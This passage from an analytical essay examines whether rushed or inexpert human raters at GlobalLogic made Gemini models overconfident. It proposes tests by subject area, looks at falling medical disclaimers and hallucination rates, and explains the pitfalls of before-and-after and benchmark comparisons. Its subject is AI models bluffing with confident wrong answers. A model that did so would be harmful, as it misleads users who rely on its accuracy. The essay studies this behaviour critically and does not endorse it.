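If hurried or inexpert rating made Gemini too confident, the effect should be greatest where raters were least able to check the answers. Gemini should be more overconfident about cardiology or contract law than about films and football, even after allowing for its being less accurate on specialist subjects. It should also be less overconfident about things that programs can check, such as whether code runs.

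The available results offer only weak evidence on this question. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, before it had a breakdown for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's models appeared to do worst of the major commercial models in all six subject areas, including software engineering, according to The Decoder. Weakness in every subject looks more like a general habit of guessing than the result of using raters who didn't know enough about medicine. But the subject scores combine knowledge with guessing, and the software questions ask for facts like version numbers, not code that a program could run. All the benchmark's questions are also aimed at experts, so there are no everyday questions for comparison.

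Medical disclaimers are another test of the rater explanation. If Google's guidelines required them, even hurried raters should have kept them common, since a missing disclaimer is easy to spot. Instead, they almost disappeared from Gemini's answers to written questions. The rater explanation could still hold if GlobalLogic's super raters, who edited answers to sound natural, cut the disclaimers as padding, which is quite possible. But if the explanation fits both more disclaimers and fewer, neither result supports it much.

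The rule against skipping specialist prompts leads to the most precise prediction. If flagged ratings entered training, Gemini models trained after December 2024 should be more overconfident on specialist subjects than earlier ones, with less change on everyday subjects. Medical disclaimers fell between a 2024 model and a 2025 one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but most of that fall probably happened too early for the rule to have caused it. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash was already leading one of Google's benchmarks about a week after GlobalLogic passed on the new rule, though Google may have gone on training the model before its full release.

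Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 had hallucination rates of around 90 percent, but both came out after the rule changed, so those rates don't show whether there was a rise. The rate then fell steeply in 2026, with no public sign that Google had restored skipping or given its raters more time. Google may have improved rating conditions without outsiders reporting it, or it may have found another way to overcome whatever effect those conditions had.

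The rater explanation should also predict which companies' models bluff most. For it to hold, Anthropic's raters would need to have had more time or expertise than Google's in 2025, and OpenAI's would need to have worked under conditions about as bad as Google's. Testing this would require comparable accounts from raters at all three companies, not just Google.

### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak

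The new rule may not explain a difference in style between Gemini models from before and after December 2024, because other changes could also have caused it. A new Gemini version usually comes with new training data and methods as well as new ratings. Google also ended its contract with Appen in 2024, and raters at GlobalLogic described guidelines that kept changing.

Models across the industry were also hedging less. Across all the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, disclaimers on written questions fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025. An informal analysis, *Sophistication disinhibition relationship in language models*, used a panel of three AI judges and also found less formality and hedging in newer models from several providers. Gemini would therefore probably have hedged less after December 2024 even if GlobalLogic had never changed its rules.

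Subtracting the change in a comparison group, as researchers often do to account for a shared trend, doesn't work well for the disclaimers. Gemini's disclaimer rate fell by 55 percentage points between 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, while Claude's fell by less than one point between 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude's rate started at 2.5 percent and could hardly fall further, so the 54-point difference mostly reflects where the two models started.

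Revising a benchmark can also change a model's score. Argon's hallucination rate was 15 percent on the original benchmark and 4 percent on the revised one. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, and it warns that changes in most models' overall scores reflect the new question set. Someone who compared an old Gemini on the first version with a new Gemini on the second could mistake the effect of the new questions for a change in Gemini's behaviour.

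A better comparison would ask old and new versions of Gemini and its rivals the same questions, and would match specialist questions with everyday ones that are equally hard for the models. Suppose that after the rule changed, Gemini's hallucination rate rose from 60 to 80 percent on the specialist questions and from 50 to 60 percent on the everyday ones. The rise would be 10 points larger on the specialist questions. If it was also 7 points larger for rivals' models over the same period, the no-skip rule and anything else specific to Google could explain only the remaining 3 points.
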